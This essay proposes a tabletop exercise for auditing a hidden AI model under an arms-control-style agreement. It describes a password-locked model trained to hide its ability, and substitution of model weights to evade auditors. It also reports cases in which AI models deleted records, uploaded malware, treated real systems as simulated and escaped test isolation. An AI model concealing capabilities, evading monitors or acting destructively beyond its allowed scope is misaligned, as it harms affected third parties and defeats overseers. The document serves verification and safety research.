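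Auditors have secrets to protect too. A test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information, and a developer who sees the questions can train the model to pass. Test-ban inspectors have less of this problem, because a state that sees all their measurements still cannot change how xenon behaves. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose a neutral data centre, overseen by both sides, where programs could use each side's secrets without revealing them to the other. They think such a system could be ready within a few years if states made a serious effort.

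One investigation shows how much access a developer can grant by consent. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who are free to share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks, about as long as a basic test-ban inspection, and can be extended only if both sides agree. An exercise could use these generous terms as the rules for a cooperative developer. Getting similar access to an uncooperative one would require a treaty.

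### Two weeks in Tarvela

Suppose an agreement bans AI models that can take over a company's network without human help. The invented state of Besmark accuses its neighbour Tarvela of keeping such a model at Tarvela's national AI laboratory. The laboratory has declared only two models, both harmless.

The organizers replace hacking with a harmless skill, solving puzzles in a made-up programming language, because nobody should build a dangerous hacking model for a rehearsal. They train an openly available model to solve the puzzles, then train it to fail unless the prompt contains a password. They also write a version of the case in which Tarvela is innocent and draw lots to decide which version to use, so the auditors can't assume there is something to find. In the version below, Tarvela is guilty.

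The exercise has 35 participants: 12 auditors, ten people playing Tarvela, six controllers, five evaluators and two people playing Besmark. Unlike in Jordan, two of the accused state's players must know that it is guilty, because they may move the hidden model during the exercise.

The organizers plant three pieces of evidence. The first is the undeclared model itself, on a server in one of the laboratory's rooms. The second is a six-day gap in the laboratory's training log, when its electricity records show 64 chips running at full power. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 advanced chips draw about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt each, so 64 chips would use about 9,200 kilowatt-hours in six days. The third is a message containing a request that an engineer leave "the evening build" off the inventory.

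Two other leads are innocent. One is a large weather simulation that used a lot of electricity in another week. The other is a compressed copy of a declared model. Compression changes the weights, so the copy has a different hash and looks like an undeclared model.

| Days | The auditors request | Tarvela's answer | Control event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A list of all models, with their hashes | Lists the two declared models | None |
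| 3–4 | Training logs and electricity records | Provides both, without staff names | None |
| 5–6 | Tests of the declared models | Agrees after checking the test program | A newspaper accuses the auditors of stealing a model |
| 7–8 | Access to every server room | Declares one room restricted for military reasons | The laboratory updates a declared model overnight |
| 9–10 | Hashes of all models in the restricted room | Refuses, then accepts a program that reports only how many are not on the list | An engineer offers to talk in private |
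| 11–12 | Tests of the unlisted models | Allows 500 questions and a little retraining | Tarvela may delete or move one file |
| 13–14 | Comments on the preliminary findings | Says that every unlisted model is a compressed copy | None |

On day 10 the program reports two unlisted models. One answers almost exactly like a declared model, which supports Tarvela's explanation. The other answers differently and does badly on the puzzles, but improves sharply after retraining on a few correct answers. The improvement is suspicious but not conclusive, because models that are not hiding ability sometimes improve too, as UK AISI's auditing game showed. The electricity records and the gap in the log make the case much stronger, because they show that somebody used a lot of computing power without recording it.

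The control events test the rules as well as the auditors. After the overnight update, the tests from days 5 and 6 no longer apply to the model in use, and the manual should specify whether the auditors can repeat them. If the auditors meet the engineer secretly, they may learn where the model is, but Tarvela can then accuse them of spying. If Tarvela deletes the undeclared model on day 11, the auditors still have a signed record that the restricted room held two unlisted models the day before.

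The evaluators settle their questions before the exercise begins:

- When did the auditors notice the gap in the log, and how soon did they act on it?
- Did they distinguish the compressed copy from the undeclared model?
- Did any request go beyond their mandate?
- Could a second team reach the same conclusion from the signed records?
- How many of Tarvela's secrets did they take home?

To test whether the auditors take away confidential information unrelated to the accusation, the organizers hide five invented secrets, such as a customer list and the location of a military computer, among the laboratory's records. After the exercise, the evaluators search the auditors' notes and devices for them. The team passes if it identifies the undeclared model by day 12, makes no false accusation and leaves with no more than one of the secrets. In the version where the laboratory is innocent, the team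 passes if it reports no violation and states clearly which rooms it could not examine.

### What a laboratory test would miss

An auditor could score perfectly on a laboratory test and still fail in Tarvela by spending twelve days on the two declared models. The exercise tests whether a team can decide what to examine, combine electricity records with a model's answers, and get useful access from people who keep refusing it. It also tests whether the auditors treat a refusal as a reason to look further or as proof of guilt.

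The findings must also persuade people outside the team. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts the physical measurements used in arms control, which experts can check independently, with methods for interpreting a model's internals, which do not yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept. In Tarvela, readings from an electricity meter might convince more governments than an excellent analysis of the model's activations. At the end, the players representing Besmark could say which evidence they would have been willing to act on.

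The exercise is much worse at measuring technical skill, because twelve people share one result and look for a single planted model with a harmless skill. Organizers would still need the laboratory tests to find out how often each group of auditors misses a defect.

### Why the exercise needs verified isolation

The computers in Tarvela hold invented companies, people and messages, and AI models act on them. If one of those computers could reach the internet, a model might treat a real organization as part of the story. This has already happened. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, examines four cases in which Claude models attacked real systems during hacking tests. One outside partner built all the tests. The instructions told each model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

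In one case Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept concluding that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after a fuller investigation it also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. It believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

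Calling something an exercise therefore does not keep it from affecting real systems. The label may make an accident worse, because a model that treats everything as pretend may ignore warning signs. Someone who did not build the Tarvela network should try to reach the internet from every machine before the exercise starts, and again after each change. Removing the cable that connects the network to the internet is safer than relying on a setting to block access. The organizers should also check that no real company uses a name invented for the exercise, and tell each AI agent exactly which systems it may touch.

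This check must allow for a model trying to escape. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Weaker models would reduce the risk, and much of the Tarvela exercise would work just as well with them.

The controllers also need an alarm triggered by network traffic. Anthropic found that some of its monitors, which check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Searching the records afterwards is slow and can miss incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found a fourth only when collecting more records for METR, and then searched roughly 481 million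 transcripts for others.

### Weights can move

An AI model is much easier to hide than the evidence in a test-ban inspection area. The area can't be moved, and no government can change the rate at which its evidence fades. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a small portable drive. A government could copy it to another building, delete the original and leave a harmless model in its place before the auditors start work.

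The computers that run the model are harder to move, but only large installations are easy to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres with at least 10,000 advanced chips if nobody is trying to hide them. A hundred such chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking air conditioning. If a state hides its computers, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection.

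Better records would make substitution harder at the sites auditors can visit. Harack and colleagues describe a "proof of training", which lets a verifier confirm that a particular model came from the declared data and training process. A state could not then easily pass off an unrelated model as the declared one, but the proof would not cover other models elsewhere.

Auditors should report only on the models and rooms they examined. The search for hidden data centres should rely on satellite imagery, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Exercises should still include substitution, because it is easy to simulate and a likely way to cheat.

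### Secrets, and hosts who want the exercise to succeed

Governments may refuse access even when they are complying. Daley warns of a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict inspections, the restrictions leave doubts about its compliance, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access. Disputes over access are partly political. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year for a complete test ban, the United States wanted seven, and the talks failed.

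AI could make the circle worse because it can extract secrets from data that look harmless. Chip activity over several months might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilize its computers in a crisis. Daley therefore wants the inspected side to be able to check what information the auditors collected, kept and passed on. The five secrets planted in Tarvela would test this only crudely, because they would reveal careless note-taking but not what an intelligence agency could later infer from the permitted data.

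Harack thinks the current software for keeping data private is probably good enough for commercial models but might not withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. The first exercises with real models should therefore use commercial ones and avoid military laboratories.

Players who volunteer for an exercise also behave differently from a government with something to lose. The volunteers in Tarvela do not fear inspectors as Saddam Hussein did. According to Harack and colleagues, he obstructed UN inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security forces to attack his regime.

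Organizers can at least make the host less helpful. They could recruit security professionals to play Tarvela and reward them for keeping the model hidden, as the red team tried to do in UK AISI's auditing game. In some exercises, Tarvela could expel the auditors without warning on day 9, leaving them to write their report from what they had. This would add no cost and would let auditors practise a situation that the test-ban exercises have avoided. It would better prepare them for obstruction, though nobody could use the results to estimate how often a real cheat would succeed.

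### Twice a year instead of once a decade

The test-ban exercises took place six and then twelve years apart. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of six to 24 months, so six to 24 cycles would have passed in the twelve years between the exercises in Jordan and Namibia. Auditors who had practised only in Jordan would have been out of date by the Namibia exercise.

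AI exercises can be held more often because they are much smaller. The Namibia exercise used about 250 people over six weeks, or at most 1,500 person-weeks. Tarvela needs 70 person-weeks and no aircraft or 150-tonne shipment. Writing the case and preparing the models would add to that total, but the organizers could reuse the computers and much of the software.

A reasonable plan would be a two-week exercise every six months, with a longer one every two years in which a developer opens part of a real data centre. Each short exercise should use a new case and a new generation of models. It should also retest every serious fault from the previous exercise, because changing the manual may not fix the fault. At least half of each team should be new, because the same 12 people would mostly learn how the organizers think if they took part every time.

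### Who could run the exercises

The network of government AI institutes could start these exercises soonest. Its members have already run joint tests, and they employ many of the people who would play the auditors. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, outlines how this network could lead to an international agency that would eventually hold trial inspections of data centres. But the network does not include China or Russia, and Belfield expects the agency would probably begin without China too. An exercise among allies could reveal many practical faults, but it would give rivals little reason to trust the auditors.

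The institutes would also need help isolating the models they test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in the separate incident during UK AISI's own hacking tests, the institute deliberately gave the model internet access. The network should therefore ask an outside security team to approve each exercise before it starts.

The best long-term home for the exercises would be a new preparatory body, like the one the test-ban signatories created by resolution, because it would have a permanent staff, a budget and a place to keep the manual and the list of faults. But states would first have to sign a treaty, or at least agree to found the body, and international organizations can be slow even then. Belfield notes that the IAEA did not have its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, well over a decade after its founding.

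A small group of states could move faster and include rivals from the start. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral arms treaties rely on the parties to inspect each other in 95 percent of cases, while treaties with many members use an institution's inspectors in about half. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues recommend that governments start by overseeing AI laboratories under bilateral arrangements, while laying the groundwork for a wider institution. National programmes could also contribute. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes an American verification project that would explore on-site inspections and possibly work with similar projects abroad.

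The best first step would be for the United States, China and two or three other states to run a small exercise, with staff from the institutes as advisers. A state that neither rival considers hostile could host it and choose the controllers. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for real verification, in which a national office would hire citizens of third countries to carry out interviews. The participants would not need to agree on a treaty or reveal any of their own models. The exercise could last two weeks and use an open model that both sides already have, with Tarvela's invented secrets as the information in dispute.
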